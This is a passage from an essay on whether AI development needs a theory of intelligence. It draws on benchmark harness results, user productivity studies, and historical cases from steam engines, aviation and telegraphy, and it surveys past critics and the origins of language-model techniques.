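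In Astra's case, the change removed a hindrance, because the Provider Adapter let the model work the way its training had prepared it to. ARC Prize still reports both scores because it thinks that a truly general intelligence should be able to manage with the Standard harness, and that only a shared harness allows a fair comparison between companies.

A different harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own programs as it played. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people it tested had no such tools.

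OpenAI's engineers didn't need a theory of intelligence to work this out. They read through the model's attempts and compared the harness with the conditions of its training. They learned why the model did badly at the games, but their explanation covered only how one company's models work with one piece of software.

### Would an explanation have helped the users?

The programmers in METR's first trial could have corrected their biggest mistake by timing their work with and without AI. They could not have worked out those times from any account of how neural networks learn.

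The trial included a rough test of this. Becker and colleagues gave 54 machine-learning experts from leading AI companies and universities a detailed description of the study and asked them to predict the result. The experts presumably knew far more than the programmers about how the models worked, yet their average prediction, that AI would cut the time by 38 percent, was less accurate than the programmers' own. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experts weren't familiar with the projects, but their expertise clearly didn't make up for that.

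Learning about earlier mistakes may help more. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an interactive dashboard for their data. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may have overcorrected. Either way, they probably differed from the other groups because they knew how people misjudge AI, rather than because they understood AI itself better.

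Even people who follow AI closely can lack basic facts about what a test measured. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gave its ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9 percent. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, admits that the site's own coverage had compared this figure with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7 percent, still eight times Sol's score. But a reader deciding whether to switch models should know how much of the improvement came with the model and how much depends on the software around it.

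Users mostly lack reliable knowledge of where their systems fail and how much they help. They can get much of it by timing their work, checking samples of the output and trying the same task with different settings. Neither Becker and colleagues nor Vafa and colleagues tested whether teaching people how models work would improve their judgement, so such teaching might still help, particularly with tasks that nobody has tried. But a user who finds that a model adds up payments badly can use a spreadsheet for that job without learning why the model makes mistakes.

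## Did earlier technologies work before anyone could explain them?

Piano makers made most of their improvements before anyone could explain why they worked. In December 2017 two AI researchers argued in public about whether technology usually develops this way. Ali Rahimi of Google told the audience at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). According to the journalist Matthew Hutson's account in MindBlog's *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018), Rahimi thought that researchers didn't know why some algorithms work and others don't, and had no rigorous way to choose between designs.

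Facebook's Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics and the computer before computer science. He thought this happens because theorists prefer simple problems and won't take up a complicated one until it has practical importance. He also thought that insisting on theory does harm, and he blamed it for the field abandoning neural networks for ten years or more. The networks often worked very well, but nobody could prove that training one would reach a good solution.

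In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important because they speed researchers up. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems to teach newcomers what experienced builders know by intuition, and he didn't think the problem was a lack of theory. His complaint, the best-known one about alchemy in AI, was therefore mostly a request for better teaching, which wouldn't have required a theory of intelligence.

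Others want a theory. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) compare today's AI to electricity at some point between Alessandro Volta's first battery in 1800 and James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism in 1864. In that period, people could build useful electrical devices but had no theory of them. Poggio and Gabrieli think AI can progress by intuition and brute force for now, but probably not for much longer. In an essay on The Technium, Kelly makes the stronger historical claim that the lack of a theory of heat held steam engineers back for decades.

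### Steam engines before and after Carnot

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam pump for mines in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Each stroke heated the cylinder and then cooled it, which wasted a lot of coal. This mattered less at coal mines, but the tin and copper mines of Cornwall had to bring in coal by sea. Cornish Mining World Heritage Site's *Engineers and inventors* counts only five Newcomen engines in the county by 1727 and about 20 by 1740. In 1769 James Watt patented an engine that condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot.

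Engineers compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could lift one foot with one bushel of coal. The duties below come from Nuvolari's *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001). The efficiencies are rough calculations that assume a bushel of coal weighs 84 pounds and releases about 900 million foot-pounds of heat.

| Engine | Duty (millions) | Share of the coal's heat turned into work |
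|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engine improved by John Smeaton, 1772 | 9.45 | 1% |
| Watt's early engine | 18 | 2% |
| Watt's mature engine | 26 | 3% |
| Best Cornish engines, about 1821 | 47 | 5% |
| Best Cornish engines, by 1844 | over 100 | 11% |

Most of this improvement happened in Cornwall after Watt's patent expired in 1800. In 1812 Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure steam engine there. Cornish engineers learned to shut the steam valve early in the stroke, so that the steam already in the cylinder expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way. Over the next three decades they raised the pressure, shut the valve earlier, enlarged the boilers and took great care to stop heat escaping.

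They had no adequate theory of why any of this saved coal. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot first explained what limits the work an engine can get from heat, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*. He began the book by remarking that steam engines were already well known everywhere.

An engine takes in heat *Q*h from the boiler, turns some of it into work *W*, and releases the rest, *Q*c, to the condenser. Its efficiency is *W*/*Q*h, or 1 − *Q*c/*Q*h. Carnot imagined a perfect engine that could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the condenser back to the boiler. If another engine could get more work out of the same heat, part of that work could run the perfect engine backwards and return all the heat to the boiler, with some work left over. The two engines together would do work forever without burning any fuel. Since this is impossible, no engine can be more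 efficient than the perfect one, whether it runs on steam, air or alcohol.

The limit therefore depends only on the two temperatures. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined a temperature scale on which *Q*c/*Q*h for the perfect engine equals *T*c/*T*h, the condenser's temperature divided by the boiler's. This gives the modern formula:

maximum efficiency = 1 − *T*c/*T*h

The temperatures are in kelvins, which are degrees Celsius plus 273. With a boiler at 100 °C and a condenser at 20 °C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21 percent. Heating the boiler to 180 °C raises the limit to 35 percent, while cooling the condenser to 10 °C raises it only to 24 percent. A designer who knows the formula can see that a hotter boiler offers more gain than a colder condenser, and that changing the working fluid can't raise the limit. But steam at 180 °C has about ten times the pressure of the atmosphere,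 so the designer also needs a boiler strong enough to hold it.

Trevithick's high-pressure engine was running in Cornwall twelve years before Carnot published, so Kelly is wrong that engineers learned that power comes from a difference in temperature before they invented high-pressure equipment. Kelly also leaves out Watt's patent, an obstacle unrelated to theory. The patent was so broad that Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton could block other people's improvements, including the two-cylinder engine Jonathan Hornblower developed in 1781. Nuvolari concludes that the patent greatly harmed innovation in steam power.

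Having a theory could even be worse than having none. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari describes how the engineer G. H. Palmer refused to believe the Cornish figures in 1838. Palmer had used the caloric theory, which treated heat as a kind of fluid, to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. The best Cornish engines did more than twice that. Carnot also believed in caloric, but as The Hopkin Thomas Project points out, his conclusions didn't depend on what heat is. An engineer in 1838 would have struggled to tell from the arguments alone which calculation to trust, and the measurements from Cornwall were a better guide.

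Kelly is still partly right. Cotton manufacturers in the north of England kept using Watt's low-pressure engines until at least the late 1840s. Nuvolari thinks this was partly because nobody could explain the Cornish results, so people outside the county found them hard to accept. Northern manufacturers also cared less about saving fuel. A good theory might have persuaded some of them to switch earlier, even though Cornish engineers had managed without one.

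Progress in Cornwall slowed after about 1846, and theory mattered more for some later engines. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel used Carnot's ideas to try to design an engine that would work over a much wider range of temperatures, by compressing air until it was hot enough to ignite the fuel. He couldn't build his original design, and it took years of tests to get a different version to work, but that engine was far more efficient than the steam engines of its day. Carnot's ideas had given him a reason to expect a large gain from a machine that nobody had yet built. Kelly hopes a theory of intelligence could do much the same for AI builders.

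### How the Cornish engineers improved their engines

In 1811 a group of Cornish mine managers began to publish *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly journal that listed the design of each of the county's pumping engines and how much work it did per bushel of coal. A counter in a locked box recorded each engine's strokes, so an engineer couldn't easily exaggerate its performance. Readers could see which engines did best, copy them, and build on changes that had saved coal at other mines.

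The rivals had reasons to share. Investors often held shares in several mines, so a better engine anywhere in the district could benefit them. Mines hired engineers for one job at a time, and a high duty in the *Reporter* advertised an engineer's skill. Engineers also largely stopped patenting. Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4 percent before 1813 to 0.9 percent between 1813 and 1852, the period when its engines improved most.

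Nuvolari connects these records with an argument by Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer and historian, that engineers collect data systematically to get round the lack of a theory. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, Vincenti called one such method "parameter variation". An engineer changes a design's features or operating conditions step by step and measures the performance each time. Other engineers can then use the resulting table or curves to choose a design, even if nobody can explain the numbers.

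Smeaton had already worked this way in the eighteenth century. He built a small model of a Newcomen engine and varied each part in turn, and his full-sized engine of 1772 did almost twice as much work per unit of coal as earlier ones. According to *English engineer John Smeaton's experimental method(s)*, he used his tests to check hypotheses and arrive at general maxims as well as to find the best settings.

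Such tests can also expose a bad theory. The French mathematician Antoine Parent had deduced that a waterwheel driven directly by flowing water could use no more than about 15 percent of the available power. Invention & Technology's *The Most Original* describes how Parent's figure misled the American steamboat inventor James Rumsey, even though experiments had already proved it wrong. Because a paddle wheel is essentially a waterwheel in reverse, Rumsey concluded that a steamboat would need a better means of propulsion.

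### What the Wright brothers measured

The Wright brothers used parameter variation to design their wings. They began with a formula that earlier experimenters had used, in which lift is the product of a constant, the wing's area, the square of the airspeed, and a coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. They took the coefficients from tables by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal. But their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, and they couldn't tell which number was wrong.

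That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested scores of miniature metal wings. Their balance compared the lift on each wing with the force of the same wind on a flat surface. Any error in the airspeed or the constant affected both forces equally, so it did not affect the coefficient they wanted. They varied the curve and proportions of the wings, drew up new tables, and found that a long, narrow wing did better than a short, wide one of the same area. They also worked out that the constant everyone had been using was too large.

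Their next glider flew well, and in December 1903 they flew with an engine. Mathematicians were still working out how a wing produces lift, and the Wrights didn't use their results. LeCun is right that the aeroplane came before a satisfactory theory of flight. But the brothers did a good deal of calculation. They relied on a formula, and they treated a propeller as a wing moving in a circle so that they could use their tables of lift to design it.

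Later engineers wanted to know which propeller suited which aircraft. At Stanford, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested 48 model propellers for their first report. They systematically varied blade shape, air speed and rotation speed, according to *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023).

Even these tests needed some theory, because engineers had to know how results from a scale model applied to a full-sized propeller. If a propeller of diameter *D* moves forward at speed *V* and turns *n* times a second, it advances by *V*/*n* in each turn. Two propellers of the same shape but different sizes meet the air at the same angle if *V*/(*nD*) is the same for both, and they should be about equally efficient as long as the air's viscosity and compression don't matter much. An engineer who tried ten values each of *V*, *n* and *D* in every combination would need 1,000 tests, while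 one who knew that only the ratio *V*/(*nD*) mattered could test ten values of it.

The blade's shape is harder to simplify. Testing every combination of three values for each of five features would take 243 propellers, and ten features would take 59,049. Parameter variation works best when a design has few important features, or when somebody knows enough to ignore most of the features. AI developers also use the method in scaling experiments and in ablation studies, where they remove parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes.

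A measured improvement also may not carry over to other designs. In 1928 the American government's aeronautical laboratory found in wind-tunnel tests that a new engine cover greatly reduced drag. The cover was a great success on two fast aircraft, but according to NASA's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, it would have been much less effective on a Stinson.

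Theories can be unreliable in the same way. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, recalls testing a new theory of supersonic wings in the late 1940s. It predicted that a triangular wing would have less drag if its thickest part were close to the front. Vincenti's team tested one wing with its thickest part 20 percent of the way back and another with it halfway back. The first had more drag, contrary to the theory.

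The theory left out friction. To see whether that was the reason, Vincenti's team coated the wings with a liquid that dried faster where the air was turbulent, which is where friction is higher. The flow was smooth over only about a quarter of the first wing, compared with three quarters of the second. The first wing's design had reduced one kind of drag but increased another. The experiment revealed the mistake, but the theory still helped to explain the result, because the pressures it predicted matched the places where the air became turbulent.

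### When the theory came first

Radio is a strong counterexample to LeCun's rule. Maxwell's equations implied that electric and magnetic disturbances could travel through empty space as waves, at the speed of light. In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz produced such waves and detected them across a room, and Guglielmo Marconi and others then used them to communicate. It's hard to see why anyone would have looked for invisible waves from a spark without Maxwell's theory.

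But in 1901 Marconi reported receiving a radio signal across the Atlantic, which the theory had seemed to rule out. Radio waves should travel in roughly straight lines, so many physicists had expected them to be lost in space instead of following the curve of the Earth. Scientists later found that a layer of the upper atmosphere reflects the waves back down. Maxwell's equations were correct, but people had applied them without accounting for this layer.

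Nuclear weapons depended on theory even more. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each splitting causes *k* more on average, a single splitting leads to *k*ⁿ splittings in the *n*th round. The reaction dies out if *k* is less than 1 and grows explosively if it is more. With *k* equal to 2, roughly a kilogram of uranium splits in about 80 rounds. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and *k* stays below 1.

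An engineer can improve a steam engine little by little because even a weak one pumps some water, but half the uranium a bomb needs produces no nuclear explosion to improve on. Physicists could count the neutrons coming from smaller lumps, but they needed a theory to calculate from those counts how much uranium a bomb would require. The United States tested its plutonium bomb once, in July 1945, and used the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the complete weapon.

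In the period that Poggio and Gabrieli chose, theory also kept engineers from repeating an expensive failure. By the 1850s engineers had built working telegraphs on land and under short stretches of sea, and they wanted to lay a cable across the Atlantic. Thomson calculated that the delay to a signal grows with the square of the cable's length, so a cable ten times as long would delay it a hundred times as much. Wildman Whitehouse, the electrician in charge, disputed this based on his own experiments. The cable of 1858 worked badly and failed within weeks, probably partly because of the high voltages he applied to it. The cable of 1866 had a thicker conductor and used Thomson's sensitive detectors, and it worked. Thomson made his calculation before Maxwell published, using a theory of cables rather than a complete theory of electricity.

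### How both sides choose their examples

People can make this history support either side by choosing which theory to ask about. Radio came before information theory, as LeCun says, but after the theory of electromagnetic waves. He also says that the computer came before computer science, but Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. Those who favour theory can do the same. Volta had no theory like Maxwell's, but telegraph engineers before 1864 could use Ohm's law to calculate currents.

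Both sides also draw most of their examples from technologies that eventually worked. The real alchemists spent centuries trying to turn other metals into gold. Careful record-keeping could not have helped them, because chemical reactions don't change one element into another. With a theory of the atom, they would have known to stop. Fusion power is an awkward case for the side that favors theory, since physicists have understood the basic reactions for most of a century and still haven't built a commercial power station. Nobody in this dispute has chosen a list of technologies by a neutral rule and counted how many worked before anyone could explain them, so LeCun's "almost always" is only an impression.

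The examples also tend to be machines whose faults are easy to see. The owner of a bad steam engine, for instance, can tell from the fuel bill that it burns too much coal. But a bad cipher seems to work perfectly well to the people using it, because an enemy who has broken it will keep quiet, so trial and error is a poor way to improve ciphers. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares cryptography before the work of Claude Shannon, and of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, to alchemy.

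Steam and flight show that people can sometimes build a working machine, and then make it several times better, without a theory of why it works. Cornish engineers had weak engines to improve, an agreed measure of success and many chances to try again, and each new engine was fairly similar to the last. AI developers often have the same advantages, so they have good reason to expect further gains from trial and error. They have less reason to expect it to work for a design unlike any they have tested, as with the Atlantic cable, or for faults that don't show up in their measurements. Duty measured the coal savings that Cornish mine owners wanted, but a benchmark score is usually a substitute for what an AI system's users want, so developers can raise the score for years without finding out how much the users have gained.

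## Were today's AI systems built without a theory of intelligence?

Engineers built steam engines and aeroplanes before anyone could fully explain them, but several well-known writers argued that artificial intelligence could not be built this way. They wrote before most people had heard of large language models, so we can compare what they ruled out with what developers have built since.

### What did the critics say was impossible?

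Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, listed five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence: running the best neural networks on a supercomputer as fast as the human brain, waiting for the internet to become complex enough, typing in a huge number of common-sense facts, copying the brain part by part, and simulating evolution. He conceded that the last two would eventually work, though simulating evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. He made no such concession for neural networks.

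Yudkowsky reasoned that ignorance is a fact about a person, not about a network, so not knowing how a network works can't be what makes it work. He compared AI researchers to alchemists who couldn't say why their recipe should produce gold. He argued that people trying to build AI without a theory had no grounds for expecting to succeed, or for predicting that the result would be good if they did, though he didn't claim that success was impossible.

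The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating him, replied that some systems are just a mass of details, and that the record of great insights in AI wasn't encouraging. But Hanson also doubted the method that developers went on to use. In *Shared AI Wins* (2008), he called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. He thought an AI would have to inherit a large part of what people already know. He was too pessimistic about the method, but he had a point about inherited knowledge, since language models get theirs from trillions of words that people wrote.

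The physicist David Deutsch made a stronger claim in his 2012 essay *Creative blocks* (abridged version, Oxford Martin School, 2012). He was sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was possible, because a computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, including a brain. But he thought researchers had made no progress in six decades because they misunderstood how people create knowledge. According to the philosopher Karl Popper, people guess at explanations and then criticise the guesses, rather than extracting theories from observations. Deutsch wrote that without Popper's account nobody could even begin to guess what an AGI program would have to do. He thought trying to build a machine that turned experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas was as hopeless as treating infections by balancing the humours.

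*David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes his main argument. Programmers usually start by specifying the right outputs, but if they want a program that will explain dark matter, listing the acceptable explanations means they have already done the creative work. Deutsch also thought that simulated evolution wouldn't help produce a program that could pass for human in conversation, because whoever judged the candidates would need the ability the programmers were trying to produce. One commenter answered that a program could generate explanations of dark matter and check them against data, so the only problem was efficiency. Another pointed out that biological evolution had produced human intelligence without aiming at it.

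Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later the neuroscience company Numenta, told MIT Technology Review in *We'll never have true AI without first understanding the brain* (2021) that people have to figure out what intelligence is before they make AI. He said the best way to do that is to study brains. He wanted to copy the brain's principles, not the brain itself. He called the AI of the time useful but not intelligent.

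Hawkins gave a more testable version in IEEE Spectrum's *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex*. He said any thinking machine would need three features of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of a mammal's brain: it learns by growing new connections without disturbing old memories, represents each thing with a small share of its cells, and learns through movement. He attributed AI's inability to reason, plan or act creatively to the differences between artificial networks and brains.

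### Where did the parts of a language model come from?

Neural networks began as an analogy with the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as switches that fire when enough of their inputs do, and artificial neurons still add up weighted inputs. The analogy also encouraged some researchers. Steve Byrnes reports in *Book review* that Andrew Ng, a leading deep learning researcher, said Hawkins helped convince him that a simple learning algorithm could reach AGI if scaled up, though Hawkins scoffs at the networks that Ng and others built.

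**Backpropagation**, the method that works out how to adjust each parameter, came from calculus. Suppose that a parameter *w* affects a neuron's output *h*, which affects the loss *L*. The chain rule says that

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂h × ∂h/∂w

If a small rise in *w* raises *h* by three times as much, and a small rise in *h* lowers the loss by half as much, then raising *w* slightly lowers the loss by 1.5 times the change in *w*. Backpropagation starts from the loss and works backwards through the layers, reusing each result, so it finds the effect of every parameter with about as much computation as three runs of the network. Without it, the program would have to change each parameter slightly and run the network again, which would mean a billion runs for a billion parameters.

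The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method behind backpropagation in 1970 to track rounding errors in computer programs. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular for neural networks in 1986. They didn't get it from studying the brain, and in 1989 the biologist Francis Crick complained that real nerve cells don't seem to work that way. Programs can use calculus to work out which small changes to a network will reduce its error, but researchers had to learn by experience that repeating those changes in a large network usually leads to a good result.

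The transformer, the network design behind most language models, came mainly from engineering. Earlier language networks processed a sentence in order, so a computer couldn't start on the tenth word before finishing the ninth. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, published a design that processes all the words of a training text at once. For each word, it scores how relevant the other words are, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in information from those words in proportion to their weights. Researchers call this "attention". They had introduced it earlier to help translation programs refer back to the original sentence, not to model human attention.

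Some theory went into the details. The network gets each score by comparing two lists of *d* numbers, and for random lists the score is typically about √*d* in size, or 8 if *d* is 64. A word that scores 8 higher than another would get *e*⁸, or about 3,000, times its weight. The network would ignore nearly everything else and learn very slowly. Vaswani and his colleagues suspected this was happening, so they divided the scores by √*d*, which cuts the ratio in this example to about 2.7. They settled other choices, such as how many sets of attention weights to use, by seeing which version translated best. In 2020 one of them, Noam Shazeer, tried variants of another part of the transformer and found some that worked better. He offered no explanation for their success, which he credited to "divine benevolence". Many language models now use one of his variants.

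Hinton told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that the transformer was a conceptual breakthrough and that deep learning would need quite a few more to match people. Agüera y Arcas, by contrast, told Poggio Lab that there is nothing magical about the transformer, and that other very large networks work in much the same way but differ in how efficiently they use computing power. Even on Hinton's view, the transformer was a new idea about how to process text, and nobody derived it from a theory of intelligence.

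**Next-word prediction** has the strongest roots in theory. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, used prediction to measure how much information English text carries. In one experiment, a person guessed a passage letter by letter and got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right on the first try.

The usual training loss comes from the same mathematics. Suppose that "pepper" follows "salt and" 80 percent of the time, and the model gives it probability *q*. If we lump all the other words together, the average loss is

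−0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*)

This is about 0.69 when *q* is 0.5, and 0.93 when *q* is 0.99. It is lowest, at 0.50, when *q* is 0.8. A model can therefore minimise its loss only by matching the real frequencies. But the formula doesn't show what else a model will be able to do once it predicts well.

Almost nobody expected next-word prediction to lead to general intelligence. In 2015 Agüera y Arcas's team at Google worked on it for a phone keyboard. He told Poggio Lab that he hadn't expected it to lead to general intelligence and hadn't known anybody who claimed it would. He knew the idea, which goes back at least to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, that brains exist to predict the future, but it didn't seem plausible to him that brute force would be enough. Like most others, he expected to need some special structure as well, which he jokingly calls pixie dust. He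 changed his mind in 2021 after long conversations with LaMDA, a Google language model that could write short working functions that weren't in its training data and explain why a joke was funny.

His account is only one person's memory of the people he knew, and there were exceptions. In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter offered prize money for compressing text from Wikipedia, on the grounds that good compression requires good prediction and therefore intelligence. But the developers of language models found out what prediction could do mostly by training models and observing the results. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and were surprised to find that one of its units tracked whether a review was positive. Two years later, OpenAI researchers got GPT-2 to produce summaries by adding "TL;DR:" to the end of an article,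 although they hadn't trained it to summarise.

**Reinforcement learning**, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, came from psychology and mathematics. Psychologists had long known that animals repeat what brings a reward, and in the 1950s Richard Bellman worked out how to choose actions when the reward comes later. In a simple version for language models, the model writes several answers, and training makes those with above-average reward more probable.

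Theory explains why this should raise the average reward, but not how the model will get it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model it had trained on problems with checkable answers, mainly by rewarding correct ones. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. The model also began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps, though nobody had told it to.

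### What happened when the explanation was wrong?

If a method comes from theory, finding a mistake in the theory ought to matter. Batch normalisation is a case where it hardly did. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced the method in 2015. During training, a network processes examples in small batches. For each neuron, batch normalisation takes the outputs *x* across the batch and replaces them with

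*y* = γ(*x* − *m*)/√(*v* + ε) + β

Here *m* is the batch's mean, *v* is its variance, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned during training. If a neuron's outputs for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, their mean and variance are both 5, and normalization changes them to about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 before γ and β adjust them.

Each layer of a neural network learns from the outputs of the layer before it, and these keep shifting as the earlier layer learns. Ioffe and Szegedy called this problem "internal covariate shift" and argued that batch normalisation reduces it by holding the outputs steady. With batch normalisation, an image classifier reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. Other developers soon adopted the method, and many repeated the explanation. Rahimi used batch normalisation as an example in his talk on alchemy.

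In 2018 Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Madry of MIT tested the explanation that batch normalisation works by keeping each layer's outputs steady. They trained one network without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added after the normalisation. They kept changing the noise's mean and variance, which made the outputs shift even more than in the network without batch normalisation. If the explanation were right, the noisy network should have done badly. It trained almost as well as the one with batch normalisation and no noise, and clearly better than the one without batch normalisation. Adding the same amount of noise to a network without batch normalisation stopped it from training at all.

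They also measured the shift more directly, by checking how much the best adjustment for one layer changed once the earlier layers had been updated. Batch normalisation often didn't reduce this change, and sometimes increased it. They proposed that the method works by making the loss landscape smoother, so a program can take larger steps without going wrong. They supported this with measurements and with proofs for simplified cases only.

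Developers didn't have to change anything, because the method worked as well as before. Language models mostly use a related method that normalises the numbers for each word separately, and many use a version that doesn't subtract the mean. But a researcher who believed the first explanation could have wasted time looking for better ways to hold the outputs steady, when that was not what made training faster.

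### Does "The Bitter Lesson" show that theory is useless?

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers have repeatedly held AI back by building their own ideas about thinking into their systems. He says such ideas help at first, but general methods overtake them as computing gets cheaper. In 1997 a program beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same pattern appeared in Go about twenty years later. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only methods for searching and learning, because the contents of minds are too complex to write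 down.

Sutton's history is slightly oversimplified. The program that beat Kasparov also scored positions using thousands of chess features, and grandmasters helped its designers. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture.

His essay is good evidence against one kind of theory, an account of the contents of thought that programmers can copy into a machine. It isn't evidence against a theory of how search and learning work, which would be useful to anyone who took his advice. Sutton also doesn't think that language models prove him right. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they depend heavily on human knowledge and may themselves lose out to systems that learn from experience.

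### Which claims have failed?

Developers have now built systems that do much of what Hawkins said AI couldn't. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, even with the Standard harness, is further evidence. These systems may lack other abilities, but they can reason and plan to a considerable degree.

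Today's AI systems reason with only some of Hawkins's three features. He allowed that a machine could "move" by following links and opening files, as AI agents now do. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each word, but this only loosely resembles what brain cells do, and engineers adopted it to save computing. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't learn continuously as a brain does. Continuous learning may well be useful, but it can't be necessary for reasoning if a system can reason without it. Birds, which have no neocortex, similarly cast doubt on whether intelligence requires one. Mind Matters' *Intelligence* quotes Byrnes on a comparison that found no obvious difference in intelligence between birds and primates with equal numbers of neurons in the relevant brain areas.

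Deutsch's argument about specifications also overlooks that programmers don't need to know an answer in advance if they can check one. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used language models to propose changes to programs, scored each program automatically, and kept the best for further changes. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, whereas the best known general method, from 1969, took 49. The scoring program could count multiplications and check the result, but it couldn't have invented the method.

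This doesn't answer Deutsch completely, because nobody has an automatic test for a good explanation of dark matter. He also distinguishes general intelligence sharply from what AI systems do. *Knowledge creation and its risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, includes the claim that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations. But he accepts a test that Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed. Deutsch would be convinced if a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. If developers built such a model by today's methods, his claim that they first need Popper's philosophy would be false.

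Yudkowsky's claim about justified hope was reasonable in 2008, when neural networks had produced few impressive results, but later evidence weakened it. By 2020, scaling laws gave researchers good reason to expect a larger model to predict better, even without the insight he thought they needed. High test scores don't refute his separate claim that people can't foresee whether an AI they don't understand will turn out well.

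### Were these systems the right test?

Some people reply that language models aren't the kind of intelligence that was in dispute. LeCun has argued for years that they are a detour on the way to human-level AI, because they learn from text instead of building a model of the physical world that they can plan with. But he thinks inventions usually come before theories, so he isn't asking for a theory first. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that networks would stay unreliable unless developers combined them with explicit symbols and rules.

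A critic can fairly say that a system isn't intelligent if they said beforehand what would count. Marcus did this in 2022, when he offered a bet on five things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029. They included following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and turning any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. A system could pass or fail such tests whether or not its developers had a theory of intelligence. But if "true" intelligence is defined as working on the same principles as a brain, then true AI needs those principles by definition, and no machine could show otherwise.

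A better reply is that the builders did use theory. The blogger segyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks* that people understand the mathematics for making a network, or they couldn't write the code. That's right, and Shipper's story of researchers who gave up on theory and simply trained networks leaves it out. Builders relied on calculus, probability and information theory, much as the Wrights relied on a formula for lift. But people use the same mathematics to train networks that sort handwritten digits or filter spam. It doesn't distinguish an intelligent system from one that isn't, so it isn't a theory of intelligence.

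Others reply that developers can follow a recipe without understanding why it works. Yudkowsky now makes this point with Nate Soares in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They guess that research into how models work internally is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth as far along as it needs to be to tackle the big problems in AI. But people who make this reply accept that developers can build capable systems without that understanding, so it doesn't show that developers needed a theory of intelligence to get this far.

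## How do builders improve systems without such a theory?

Developers can improve language models without knowing what intelligence is. Cornish engineers could try a new engine and compare its coal consumption with the last one's, but a company can usually afford to train a model of the largest size only once. So developers measure small models and use the results to guess how a large one will perform. They also run programs that try many changes and keep the ones that raise a score.

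### Predicting a large model from small ones

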